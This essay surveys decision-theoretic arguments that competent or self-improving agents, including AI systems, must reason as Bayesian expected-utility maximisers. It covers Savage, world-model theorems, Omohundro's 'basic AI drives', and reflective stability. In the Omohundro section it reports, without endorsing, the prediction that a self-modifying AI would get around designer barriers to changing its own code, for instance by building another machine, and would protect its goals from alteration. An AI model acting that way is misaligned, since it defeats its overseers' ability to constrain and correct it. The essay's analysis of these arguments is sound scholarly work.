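Another problem is that, even if degrees of belief must be probabilities, someone's betting preferences may not determine which probabilities she has. Suppose she is indifferent between $1 if it rains and $1 if it doesn't. She may have a credence of 1/2 in rain and value the dollar equally in either weather. Or she may have a credence of 2/3 in rain and value money half as much when it rains. The two bets are then worth the same to her, because 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3 × 1.

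More generally, choices reveal only the product of probability and utility in each state. Doubling a state's probability, halving the utilities in that state, and then rescaling all the probabilities to add up to 1 leaves every choice unchanged.

Savage's state independence axiom doesn't prevent this, because it only requires her to rank outcomes the same way in every state, and someone who values money half as much in the rain still prefers more money to less. His theorem gives a unique probability only because it describes her with utilities that don't vary with the state, so it assigns both versions of this person a credence of 1/2.

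Watching her learn wouldn't show which credence she has either. Suppose again that dark clouds appear on 80% of rainy mornings and 20% of dry ones, and that she conditionalizes when she sees them. If she starts with a credence of 1/2 in rain and values money equally in either weather, her credence rises to 0.8, and a dollar if it rains is worth four times as much to her as a dollar if it's dry. If she starts with 2/3 and values money half as much in the rain, her credence rises to 8/9, and the ratio is (8/9 × 1/2) / (1/9), which is also four.

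The difference affects whether her beliefs serve her ends. If rain falls on half the mornings, she is right to be indifferent between the original bets if she values money equally in either weather, but wrong if she values it half as much in the rain, because the bet on a dry day is then worth twice as much to her on average. An observer who sees only her choices can't tell whether she is making this mistake.

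### Can behaviour settle what someone believes?

Meacham and Weisberg's broader criticism is that an agent can be described as a Bayesian without being one, just as a bank machine can be described as a human teller with a tireless work ethic. They also imagine that a blow to the head gives Sherlock Holmes all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants to endanger her, but he prefers a plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences and utilities, because it uses only his preferences.

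An argument for having coherent credences therefore needs a further premise, that the probabilities and utilities in the theorem are the agent's actual ones. Meacham and Weisberg argue that this premise is either unsupported or trivial. As an empirical claim, it is unsupported because it concerns agents who satisfy all the axioms, and psychologists have never studied any. People violate the axioms in experiments like Allais's and in everyday life. For example, many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could explain this by saying that they especially enjoy the grocery bargain, but if we allow such explanations whenever we need them, the premise becomes trivial, because "utility" then means whatever makes the theory fit.

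If the premise is instead true by definition, everyone who has credences is automatically a Bayesian, so telling them to be one gives no guidance. A defender could claim only that agents should act *as if* they had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Meacham and Weisberg reply that this only repeats the assumption that agents' preferences should satisfy the axioms.

Christensen tried to link preferences to beliefs with the norm that someone more confident of B than of A should prefer to stake a desirable prize on B rather than on A. But someone with Meacham and Weisberg's rescaled beliefs also satisfies this norm, since those beliefs rank every proposition in the same order as the probabilities do. The argument therefore supports at most de Finetti's comparative rules. Meacham and Weisberg find those rules more plausible than the preference axioms meant to support them.

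A functionalist, who identifies mental states by the roles they play, can reply that having a credence of 0.2 just is being in a state that guides choices in a certain way, whether or not the number 0.2 is written anywhere in the agent's head. This is a good answer to the complaint that people don't consciously calculate probabilities. It is less convincing in Holmes's case, because belief has other roles besides guiding choice. Christensen pointed out that beliefs are also connected with emotions such as fear and anger, which can interfere with how beliefs affect action. Someone who knows that cockroaches are harmless may still leave the room instead of brushing one off the desk. A functionalist who counts all these roles needs more evidence than preferences can provide before attributing a credence to someone.

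The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* grants that the theorem doesn't prove what is in an agent's mind, but suggests that Bayesian beliefs and desires may be the best explanation of her preferences. How good this explanation is depends on the alternatives. For a single decision about whether to take an umbrella, a habit copied from her mother explains the behaviour just as well. The complete class theorem had the same problem. If an agent copes well with thousands of unfamiliar decisions, separate habits become a much less believable explanation, and she more likely draws on some general information about the world. But we can't tell from this whether she holds that information as probabilities.

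The functionalist's conclusion may be enough for predicting what a machine will do, since machines that always make the same choices pose the same dangers. But a theorem about preferences alone doesn't show that those choices will achieve anything.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, note that even an agent that acts at random may fit some set of beliefs and desires. For example, it might not care what happens. They start instead with how often an agent achieves its goals in an actual environment, and ask what it must have learned in order to achieve them that often. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had argued that, because the world is its own best model, intelligent behaviour doesn't need an internal one.

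Conant and Ashby's good regulator theorem of 1970 was an earlier attempt to prove the opposite. It is often taken to show that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. Richens and colleagues point out that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, an agent that makes its environment as predictable as possible follows a deterministic policy. Such a policy could take the same action in every state, so following one is little evidence that the agent has a model.

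Richens and Everitt proved a more informative result in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024). An agent that can adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of the process that produces its data. The 2025 theorem instead concerns agents that pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. This environment has a finite number of states, and an agent can get from any state to any other. The agent always sees which state it is in, and its actions lead to each possible next state with fixed chances, called transition probabilities.

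Goals consist of steps that the agent must achieve in order, and may offer alternatives. For example, a maintenance robot might have to repair a machine by a series of operations or else find an engineer and raise the alarm. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest alternative. The theorem requires the agent to satisfy a regret bound, which limits how far it falls short of the best possible agent:

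chance of success ≥ (1 − δ) × best achievable chance of success

This must hold for every goal of depth n or less. If the best possible robot would succeed 80% of the time and δ is 0.1, this one must succeed at least 72% of the time. The agent's preferences don't have to satisfy any axioms.

#### Reading probabilities from a robot's choices

Suppose a door opens 30% of the time when a robot pushes it. We give the robot the goal of pushing the door ten times, returning to its starting place after each attempt. With its first move, the robot chooses between "the door will open at most r times" and "the door will open more than r times", and it succeeds if it chooses correctly.

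The door has about a 0.38 chance of opening at most twice and about a 0.65 chance of opening at most three times. The best robot will therefore choose "more than r" when r is 2 or less and "at most r" when r is 3 or more. If we didn't know how often the door opens, we could infer from the switch at 3 that its chance of opening is between about 0.26 and 0.36. With 100 attempts, the best robot switches at 30, which narrows the range to about 0.296–0.306. A robot with a δ of 0.3 could switch anywhere from 29 to 31 and still satisfy the regret bound.

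Richens and colleagues use choices like these to recover each transition probability P from the agent's policy. They prove that their estimate is off by at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For a transition probability of 0.3, this gives:

| Greatest goal depth, n | Maximum error if δ = 0.1 | Maximum error if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 100 | 0.07 | 0.21 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

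Making the goals four times as deep roughly halves the maximum error. So even an agent guaranteed only a tenth of the best achievable success rate on very deep goals must have learned a good deal about its environment.

Agents can still be badly wrong about rare events. For a transition with probability 0.001, the maximum error at depth 100 with δ = 0.1 is about 0.005, or five times the probability. This matters if the rare event is a disaster, because the agent may greatly overestimate its chance or treat it as impossible.

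The result does not apply to agents that pursue only one-step goals. Suppose pushing a door opens it 30% of the time and pulling opens it 20% of the time. An agent that wants the door open on the next step should push, but it should also push if the chances are 90% and 80%, or 3% and 2%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for such goals places no useful limits on any transition probability. Policies for goals with many steps reveal more because success depends on how often something happens, not just on which action makes it more likely.

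They also trained agents on records of random behaviour in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so they didn't meet the theorem's conditions. Even so, in this small environment, doing well on average was enough for the average error in the recovered probabilities to fall in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest depth at which an agent kept its average shortfall low.

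#### A link to the world, but not to Bayes

These theorems connect an agent's probabilities to the real environment, which Savage's theorem does not do. His agent can satisfy every axiom and still be confident of falsehoods. If an agent satisfies the regret bound, its policy encodes roughly correct transition probabilities. We can also test whether an agent is competent without knowing anything about its preferences or how it works inside.

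Richens and colleagues can also adapt their method to recover what an agent believes. To do this, they assume that the agent nearly maximises its chance of success according to its own model, which may be wrong. The method then recovers that model, within the same margin of error. Their assumption requires less consistency than Savage's axioms, but it presupposes that the agent has a model.

The main theorem doesn't show that an agent represents probabilities explicitly. A robot could store a huge table listing an action for every combination of history and goal, and the method would still recover the chance of the door opening from that table. Richens and colleagues say they have proved only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it to plan or knows what it contains.

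The theorem also doesn't establish coherence, because it limits the error in each transition probability separately, so the recovered chances of an action's possible results may not add up to exactly 1. Its proof relies on goals that amount to bets about how often something will happen. Success at these goals unsurprisingly requires information about probabilities, and the theorem doesn't show how much an agent has to know if its goals never depend on such counts.

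The causal theorem requires an agent to know more. A thermometer's reading and a room's temperature rise and fall together, and an agent can learn to predict both without knowing which causes which. That may be enough for any goal if the room's setup never changes. But if someone holds a match to the thermometer, the agent needs to know that heating the thermometer won't warm the room.

The 2025 theorem doesn't involve conditionalization. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities never change, and the theorem concerns a finished policy, however the agent acquired it. Updating matters more when part of the environment is hidden, and *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to such environments. To show that competent agents must conditionalize there, a theorem would have to recover both what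 they have learned about how the environment works and how their estimates of the hidden part change with each observation.

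## Why self-improvement might push agents towards Bayesian reasoning

Omohundro predicted that self-improving machines will become Bayesian, which is a claim about how agents change, unlike the theorems about competent agents, which concern a finished policy. He made his argument in a 2007 paper, revised it in January 2008, and built on it in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), which claims that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its makers designed it very carefully.

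### From resources to rationality

The argument has four steps:

1. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources.
2. Some patterns of preference and belief use up resources with no benefit by the agent's own lights. Omohundro calls these vulnerabilities.
3. An agent that can inspect and rewrite itself has a reason to remove its vulnerabilities.
4. An agent with no vulnerabilities behaves as if it maximises expected utility, using subjective probabilities.

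In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro lists the resources as space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do useful work). A later restatement, *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), describes the pursuit of resources as a tendency that agents will act on unless something explicitly contradicts it. A goal of using as little energy as possible would presumably contradict it.

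His main example of a vulnerability is circular preferences. Suppose a woman prefers being in San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Each drive costs her $5 in fuel, which she is willing to pay to be somewhere she likes better. After three drives she is back in Palo Alto with $15 less and the same reason to set off again. Philosophers call this a money pump. For choices under uncertainty, such as bets on a roulette wheel or a horse race, the vulnerabilities are called Dutch books.

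Omohundro talked about losses instead of axioms because it is hard to argue that a machine with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms, but easier to argue that it will lose resources if it doesn't. In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007), he said the expected utility theorem shows that any agent who doesn't behave like an expected utility maximiser "is vulnerable to resource loss with no benefit". In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he added that the agent must update its probabilities by Bayes' rule.

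Natural selection also removes faults, but only those that cause losses. Omohundro recalls a male bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival. It flew at the bumper for hours and came back every day for a month. If the species had evolved among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have had more offspring. Likewise, competition pushes a business to fix only the weaknesses its rivals are currently exploiting. A self-improving system can look ahead and search its own design for faults that have never caused it a loss. Omohundro concludes that it will have an incentive to remove them all, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

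He doubts that designers could prevent this. An improvement to a machine's algorithms benefits it for the rest of its existence, so it will try to get around any barrier to changing itself. For instance, a machine designed to be averse to altering its own code could build another machine to run the altered version.

### Losses without an opponent

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, makes a similar case in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). He imagines preferring onion to pineapple on his pizza, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He pays a penny to swap a mushroom slice for a pineapple one, then accepts free swaps to onion and back to mushroom. He now has the slice he started with and one penny less. Nobody has to profit from his loss, since, as Yudkowsky notes, the penny could stand for the time he wasted moving slices around.

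In another of his examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples, and another orange for 3 apples. She ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, which is 3 fewer apples than she started with. She gave 4 apples for each orange she received but accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she traded away, and no fixed value for an orange is consistent with all three trades.

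The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that will save one child and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that would save three people, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by doing the reverse. To avoid such waste he must act as if he puts a consistent price on saving a life. (This is only roughly true when some options are too big for what remains of his budget.)

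Cases like these are better evidence for Omohundro's prediction than cases involving bookmakers, because any agent with a limited budget and many uses for it will face them. But they only show that agents need consistent rates of exchange between goods. When Yudkowsky turns to uncertainty, he considers someone who gives a coin a 60% chance of landing heads and a 70% chance of landing tails, and asks what rules for such numbers would avoid dominated strategies. He assumes the reader has already accepted a proof that agents must multiply utilities by numerical weights of some kind, which is a lot to assume in an argument meant to derive probabilities from usefulness.

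### Agents with gaps in their preferences

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, tests the argument against von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms. Omohundro's fourth step holds only if breaking any of these axioms exposes an agent to a guaranteed loss. The clearest case is transitivity, which circular preferences break, while completeness is more controversial.

The argument requires that agents who can't be represented as maximising expected utility are liable to pursue dominated strategies. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows this. Representation theorems connect the axioms with expected utility, but not with losses. The Dutch book theorem is about losses, but it constrains credences, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Money-pump arguments connect preferences with losses,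 but they depend on assumptions about how an agent handles a series of offers.

Thornley's main example of a doubtful assumption concerns agents with incomplete preferences. Suppose a woman has no preference between a flat in Palo Alto and one in Berkeley. If she were exactly indifferent, a $100 discount on one would make her prefer it. But if the flats differ in ways she finds hard to compare, she may still have no preference after the discount. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and the completeness axiom rules it out.

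Gaps in her preferences seem to make her exploitable. Say she has the Palo Alto flat at the discounted price. She doesn't prefer it to the Berkeley flat, so she might agree to swap. She doesn't prefer the Berkeley flat to the Palo Alto flat at full price, so she might swap again. She would then be paying $100 more for the flat she started with.

But her preferences never required her to make either swap. Thornley suggests that she could follow a policy of never choosing an option that she likes less than one she has already turned down. When someone offers her the Palo Alto flat at full price, she will remember that she turned down the same flat at a discount, and will stay with Berkeley. This doesn't violate any of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer Palo Alto at full price to Berkeley.

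Thornley argues that the policy will never force the agent to act against a preference, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming, and she can predict her own later choices. To force her, the policy would have to forbid an option B because it is worse than an option A that she turned down, and leave her only with an option C that is worse than B. By transitivity, C is also worse than A. She would therefore have given up A to reach a point where everything on offer was worse than A, and an agent with foresight wouldn't have done that. An agent without foresight might, but Thornley would blame her loss on her ignorance of what was coming, not on her preferences.

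Thornley thinks Omohundro's formal argument fails because it overlooks gaps in preferences. The absence of cycles isn't enough to rank options on a single scale. The woman's preferences among the flats contain no cycle, but if we treat her as indifferent wherever she lacks a preference, the Berkeley flat must have the same utility as the Palo Alto flat both with and without the discount, even though she prefers the discount. He also objects that Omohundro ignores continuity. For gambles with known chances, Omohundro offers a simpler variant of a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, which assumed all the axioms except independence.

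The same policy protects some agents whose credences aren't precise. Consider again the card that is either red or black. Suppose a woman's credence in red ranges from 0.1 to 0.9, and she prefers one option to another only if every credence in that range favours it. She then has no preference between a ticket that pays $1 if the card is red and either $0.40 or $0.50, so a trader could buy the ticket from her for $0.40 and sell it back for $0.50. If she refuses to end up with less than she has already turned down, she won't buy it back, so she avoids the loss without settling on a single credence.

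#### Choices that depend on the past

Bales replies in a footnote that Thornley is asking whether advanced AI will actually decide by maximising expected utility, whereas Bales wants a model that predicts its behaviour. Bales defines a preference as a disposition to choose one option over another, and suspects that the argument for completeness succeeds under this definition, though he doesn't work this out. Thornley holds that an agent forced to choose can still have a gap in its preferences, since it may pick arbitrarily, and that an observer could detect the gap by adding a small discount.

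A newcomer with the Berkeley flat might accept the Palo Alto flat at full price, but the woman who gave up the discount will refuse it. No utility function defined only on flats and money predicts both choices. We could define one on histories instead, so that "Palo Alto at full price after giving up the discount" counts as a separate outcome. But then the theorem would predict nothing, because, as Bales points out, any behaviour maximises some expected utility if there are no limits on what the utilities can depend on.

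*Is there a dynamic argument for expected utility maximisation?* describes a related problem with the money pump for circular preferences. The pump requires the same outcome to come up more than once, but an outcome is meant to include everything the agent cares about. If the woman enjoys touring the Bay Area, returning to Palo Alto after seeing the other two cities isn't the same outcome as never having left, and the $15 may be well spent.

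The post suggests testing decision rules on an agent who cares only about money. If a rule makes her lose money needlessly, we reject it for everyone, because the same rule should connect beliefs and desires with choices, whatever the desires are. This is a sensible way to find out how agents ought to choose, but it is less useful for predicting how machines will choose, because a machine might follow one rule for money and another for everything else.

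### Paying to avoid tiny risks

Bales thinks the exploitation argument fails most clearly for the continuity axiom. An AI designed to promote wellbeing might consider the suffering of infinitely many people infinitely bad. It would pay the same fixed amount to avoid a 10% chance of that outcome, a 0.01% chance, or any smaller one. This violates the axiom, which requires that some chance be small enough to accept.

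An agent like this may make extravagant choices, but it doesn't suffer a guaranteed loss, since each payment reduces a risk that it cares about. It isn't necessarily easy to swindle either. If someone promises it infinite value in return for £100, it has to consider whether they are lying and whether it could better pursue infinite value by spending the £100 elsewhere, which it probably could.

One response is to give up continuity, since mathematicians have models of choice that do without it. But these models constrain an agent's behaviour less, so they may be less informative. Bales is more sympathetic to keeping continuity as a simplifying assumption, as long as we remember that nobody has shown that avoiding losses requires it.

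### When a fault isn't worth repairing

Even if every departure from the axioms created a vulnerability, agents would still have to find it worth removing. Bales is unsure that AI systems will rewrite themselves as Omohundro expects. He considers a broader set of pressures, including the work of human developers, competition between systems, and the use of AI to train better AI. He accepts that these pressures will probably make advanced systems less exploitable, but doubts they will remove every vulnerability.

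One of his reasons is that some successful organisations have never removed their circular preferences. Say a company's three-member board has to rank plans X, Y and Z from best to worst. Alice ranks them Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. None of them has circular preferences, but by two votes to one the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Omohundro recognises that conflicts between rational parts often make the whole irrational, and he says that his paper describes how such collectives become rational. Yet many boards in highly competitive markets still decide by majority vote. Presumably circular preferences rarely do them much harm, or voting has benefits that make up for it.

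Bales also cites the observation that many animals come closer than humans to satisfying the axioms. An agent that notices more about the world can have more fine-grained preferences, which are harder to keep consistent. He doesn't consider this evidence decisive, and it probably isn't, since animals also face simpler choices.

His more direct argument weighs the benefits of removing a vulnerability against the resources required. A vulnerability does no harm if nobody exploits it, and people willing and able to do so may be rare, as with Dutch books. For example, if an AI has circular preferences involving a rare mineral, only someone with access to the mineral can profit. Removing the vulnerability also gives less protection than it seems to, because opponents can still use fraud, force or superior knowledge. An AI that might lose money to better-informed investors could gain more by studying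 the stock market than by making its preferences consistent.

Some vulnerabilities cause losses even when no opponent exploits them, as in Alice's fruit trades. Bales accepts this, but thinks it gives an agent a reason to fix a vulnerability only if ordinary events are likely to trigger it.

Suppose the woman with circular preferences about cities has a 1% chance each year of going round the loop once, at a cost of $15. Over ten years she expects to lose $1.50, so if finding and fixing the problem would take $2 worth of effort, she should leave it alone. Fixing it would be worthwhile if she were likely to go round a thousand times, but an agent that monitors itself, unlike the bird, could notice after a lap or two that it was getting nowhere. So the self-knowledge that lets a machine repair faults in advance also makes it safer to wait until they appear.

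Omohundro's own account of self-improvement also suggests that a system could stop looking for inconsistencies while it still has many left. He argues that a rational system will divide its resources among its parts so that adding a little more to any part would do equal good, and that it will stop deliberating when acting has a higher expected utility than further thought.

Bales makes the weaker claim that the risk of exploitation will push advanced AI closer to expected utility maximisation, especially in situations that it is likely to face and where that risk is serious. This may be enough for some of Yudkowsky's purposes. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence usually requires too much computation, but thinks we may be unable to detect a powerful machine's remaining faults. We might then do best to treat it as coherent, but we would still know little about how it reasons when nobody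 can exploit it.

### Which agents see a reason to change

*Let’s talk about “Convergent Rationality”* objects that Omohundro's argument assumes an AI that is already rational enough. It isn't clear that every AI will be or become so. For instance, a program that has learned to label photographs may never consider what would happen if it were different.

Even an agent that does consider this has to evaluate the change with the faculties it has now. Take the woman with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain. She knows that a bookmaker is about to offer her both $1 tickets at $0.60 each. For $0.05, she can change her credences to 0.5 and 0.5, and she will then refuse the tickets. Whether she thinks this is worthwhile depends on how she adds up her bets:

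| How she evaluates her bets | Keep her credences | Pay to change them |
|---|---|---|
| Adds up the results in each state | −$0.20 in rain, −$0.20 if dry | −$0.05 in rain, −$0.05 if dry |
| Values each ticket separately at her credence | $0 + $0 = $0 | −$0.05 |

If she adds up the tickets' payoffs in each state, she will see that she is sure to lose money and will pay for the change to avoid it. If she values the tickets one at a time, each looks fair, so the change seems a waste of $0.05. Explaining the Dutch book to her won't help unless she already accepts that the total in each state is what matters. If she weighs winning and losing by her own separate credences, she will refuse the tickets anyway and doesn't need the change.

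The push is much stronger for an agent who is Bayesian except in how she updates. The woman carrying a painting, for example, expected −3.38 if she treated the forecast as certain and −1 if she conditionalized, so by her own present credences she would expect to gain 2.38 by changing her plan. Brown's result implies that, by those credences, no plan is better than conditionalizing, whatever decision she faces. She can therefore use her existing standards to conclude both that she should change her plan and that she should switch to conditionalizing. But she can only reach this conclusion because she already has coherent credences and compares plans by expected utility.

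The systems Omohundro had in mind seem to begin close to this point. In his Stanford talk, he describes them as having formal models of their own programs, hardware and logic, and as treating decisions about their own code as economic decisions. Machines like these would plausibly remove the inconsistencies they found. At the Singularity Summit, he made the broader claim that systems based on neural networks, evolutionary algorithms or theorem provers would all converge, which the argument supports less well.

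### Where repairs lead

An agent may have several ways to remove a vulnerability, and the need to remove it doesn't determine which one to choose. Yudkowsky notes that there are at least six consistent ways to rank three pizza toppings, any of which would stop him paying to switch between them in a circle. The same is true of the three cities. Three of the six rankings keep two of the woman's original preferences and reverse the other, so even if she wants to change as little as possible, she has three equally good options.

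Each repair could also lead her to make choices that are worse by her present preferences. Bales makes this point about an AI with circular preferences that is designing a successor. Suppose the woman reverses her preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley. If she is later in Palo Alto, she will pay $5 to go to Berkeley, although she now thinks Palo Alto is better. Omohundro expects self-improving systems to protect their goals from change, because a successor with different goals would behave badly from their current point of view. But repairing circular preferences necessarily changes what the agent wants.

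She could avoid choosing by keeping all three preferences and adding a rule against paying to return to a city she has left. If she starts in Palo Alto, she will drive to San Francisco, then to Berkeley, and stop there. If she starts in San Francisco, she will stop in Palo Alto, and if she starts in Berkeley, she will stop in San Francisco. Each time she stops, she acts against a preference, but she never pays for more than two drives. No single ranking of the cities explains all three stopping places, so the rule ends the loop without making her an expected utility maximiser over cities and money.

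Incoherent credences can be repaired in even more ways. The woman with credences of 0.6 and 0.6 could escape the bookmaker by adopting any pair that adds up to 1, including 0.9 and 0.1. If she also insists on reducing her total squared error whatever the weather, her new credence in rain has to be between about 0.49 and 0.51. Suppose it rains on 20% of mornings. With the utilities from the original umbrella example, a credence of 0.5 in rain leads her to carry her umbrella every day, which gives her a utility of 7. A credence of 0.2 would lead her to leave it at home and get 8 on average. She was already carrying it every day before the repair, so becoming coherent has protected her from the bookmaker without improving her decisions about the umbrella.

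## Which ways of reasoning an agent would leave unchanged in itself

The woman with circular preferences could repair them in several ways, and her situation didn't determine which she would pick. Another way to predict where self-modification leads is to ask where it would stop. An agent that can redesign itself has no reason to keep changing how it reasons once it would choose the same way of reasoning again.

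A way of reasoning is reflectively stable if an agent that uses it would leave it unchanged in itself. In *Reflective stability*, Yudkowsky defines an agent as stable in a given respect if it will build only successors that think as it does in that respect. Goals are the simplest case. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives the example of offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. He refuses because he can foresee the murders and he is against murder. An agent will want to keep its goals if it cares about consequences and understands how its own design affects them. Keeping them also takes skill, since a clumsy agent may not know what a given successor would do.

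An agent that would approve of a copy of itself may still build a different kind of successor. A satisficer accepts any option whose expected utility is above some threshold. It is willing to build another satisficer, but it may also build a maximiser, which should clear the threshold too. A maximiser would build a satisficer only if it expected no other design to do better. A line of successors that began with a satisficer could therefore switch to maximising and never switch back, without any of them having found a fault in itself.

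### One list, two appointments

A LessWrong post of April 2026, *Reflectively stable consequentialists are expected utility maximisers*, turns the choice of a successor into a theorem. The leader of an organisation is retiring and must appoint one of several candidates. The new leader will then face one of several scenarios, each of which is a list of actions, and each action leads to a lottery over a finite set of outcomes. The old leader knows how likely each scenario is and what each candidate would do in it, so she can work out the overall lottery that each candidate offers. The theorem has two axioms:

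- *Consequentialism.* An agent's choice depends only on the ordered list of lotteries in front of it. Always taking the first action satisfies this axiom, and so does choosing at random.
- *Reflective stability.* If some candidate would produce the same lottery as the leader in every scenario, the leader's choice must give the same overall lottery as appointing that candidate.

In Allais's test, option A is $1 million for certain, and B is a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is an 11% chance of $1 million, and D is a 10% chance of $5 million. Some people choose A over B but D over C, and their choices show why the axioms have force together.

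Suppose a leader with these preferences has two candidates to succeed her. In one setup, a fair coin decides whether her successor will choose between A and B or between C and D. In another, the coin decides whether the successor will choose between A and B or receive C whatever they do.

| | First candidate | Second candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Successor may have to choose between C and D | Takes A or D, like the leader | Takes A or C |
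| Successor may simply receive C | Takes B or gets C | Takes A or gets C, like the leader |
| Overall lottery, in both setups | 45% nothing, 50% $1 million, 5% $5 million | 44.5% nothing, 55.5% $1 million |

To appoint someone who chooses as she would, she must pick the first candidate in one setup and the second in the other. But both setups give her the same list of lotteries, and a consequentialist can respond only to the list, so she must fail in at least one setup. If she follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p², and $5 million is worth twice as much to her as $1 million, she values the first lottery at 0.305 and the second at 0.308. So when the successor may face C and D, she appoints someone who will take C, although she would take D herself.

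The construction works because switching from A to B changes the chances in exactly the opposite way to switching from D to C. If an agent turns down a change in one scenario and the exact opposite change in another, there is always some setup in which it fails.

Circular preferences need one more step in the argument, because the woman who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley never turns down two exactly opposite changes when she chooses between cities. Suppose a coin flip decides whether her successor will choose between Palo Alto and San Francisco or between San Francisco and Berkeley. A successor with her preferences gives her an even chance of San Francisco or Berkeley, while a rival with the reverse preferences gives her an even chance of Palo Alto or San Francisco. To be stable, she must reject the rival, which means rejecting a half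 chance of Palo Alto in place of a half chance of Berkeley, even though she picks Palo Alto over Berkeley when she chooses between them directly.

### From rejected changes to utilities

The general proof plots each lottery as a point, with one axis for the probability of each outcome. Each change that a stable agent turns down is then an arrow from the lottery it chooses to one it could have had. Setups like the one with the cities show that a mixture of two rejected changes is also a rejected change, so the arrows form a convex set. No arrow has its opposite in the set. A hyperplane, or flat boundary, through zero therefore separates the arrows from their opposites.

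As in the proof of the complete class theorem, the direction perpendicular to the boundary gives weights. Here the axes are outcomes rather than states, so the weights are utilities rather than a prior. The agent always chooses a lottery with the highest expected utility under these weights.

Some arrows may lie on the boundary, which happens when two lotteries tie. Someone indifferent between tea and coffee might take whichever the menu lists first, so she would choose tea over coffee from one menu and coffee over tea from another, which the axioms forbid. A stable agent therefore needs a second utility to break ties in the first, a third to break any that remain, and so on, with at most one fewer utility than there are outcomes.

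This makes the theorem's idea of an expected utility maximiser unusual. The tea drinker counts as unstable, although she would see no loss in any change to this habit. But Bales's AI, which violates the continuity axiom by treating one outcome as infinitely bad, can be stable. Its first utility leads it to minimise the chance of that outcome, and its later utilities settle everything else.

The converse is easier to prove. A successor who maximises expected utility in every scenario also has the highest average across scenarios, whatever their probabilities. If another candidate ties with her overall, the two must also tie in every scenario with nonzero probability, and the same reasoning then applies to the next utility. So by the leader's own standards, it is always best to appoint someone like herself.

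The theorem takes the chances of every outcome and scenario as given, so it supports maximising expected utility but doesn't derive credences. An agent could satisfy both axioms without any view on whether it will rain. The proof also needs a finite number of outcomes and, according to the post, can't deal with infinite ethics.

Stability in every possible setup is a strong demand. The leader with Allais's preferences has a reason to change only if she is likely to face appointments like those in the table. The consequentialism axiom is also a strong demand, because it prevents the leader from taking account of how her list of lotteries came about. If she could do so, she could appoint her double in both setups. Thornley's agent, which never takes anything worse than an option it has already turned down, relies on this kind of information, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

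The post concedes that people choose successors no more often than they meet money pumps. But it suggests that thinking may have a similar structure, because someone who adopts a plan before the next piece of evidence arrives is in effect choosing the agent who will respond to it. It also gives reasons to doubt this. For instance, people care about their thoughts for their own sake, and thinking improves their predictions, whereas a leader's choice of successor doesn't affect how likely each scenario is.

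### Consistent choices in a decision tree

The economist Peter Hammond had reached a similar conclusion by a different route. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, considers decision trees, in which some forks are choices, some are chance events with known odds, and some reveal a state of the world whose probability nobody has supplied. Grilo (2026), in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility*, posted a summary of the theorems by the language model Claude Opus 5, which Hammond called very good. The argument begins with three premises:

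- The agent has a rule that names at least one acceptable choice at every fork in every finite tree.
- If two trees make the same consequences achievable, acceptable choices lead to the same consequences in both.
- At any fork, the agent chooses as it would if the tree began there.

Suppose the draw in Allais's test takes place in two stages. The agent first learns whether the ticket drawn is numbered 12–100. If it isn't, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. The premise about forks implies that her choice can't depend on what tickets 12–100 would have paid. The premise about consequences implies that she must make the same choice before the draw as at the fork. She must therefore prefer A to B if and only if she prefers C to D.

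In these trees, the agent's later self takes the place of the successor. With a continuity premise added, the agent must maximise expected utility. Hammond also derives subjective probabilities, which the 2026 theorem can't do. For this he assumes that the state of the world affects a choice only if it affects what the agent receives. He also assumes that the same consequences are available in every state and that the agent ranks at least three of them differently.

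In the comments on Grilo's post, Anthony DiGiovanni raised the familiar objection that such a result shows only how we can represent an agent's behaviour. If the rule allows either of two options, they count as equally good under the theorem, even if the agent found them impossible to compare.

The premise about forks also bears on updating, because it requires the agent to ignore branches that are now closed. Economists call an agent dynamically consistent if its later preferences respect the plans it made earlier. Hanany and Klibanoff describe dynamic consistency as the primary justification for Bayesian updating. In *Revisiting Savage in a conditional world*, Ghirardato (2002) derives expected utility and Bayesian updating together from axioms about choices before and after learning something. In ordinary problems an agent can keep to its plans and also ignore what would have happened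 in the closed branches, but predictors can make it impossible to do both.

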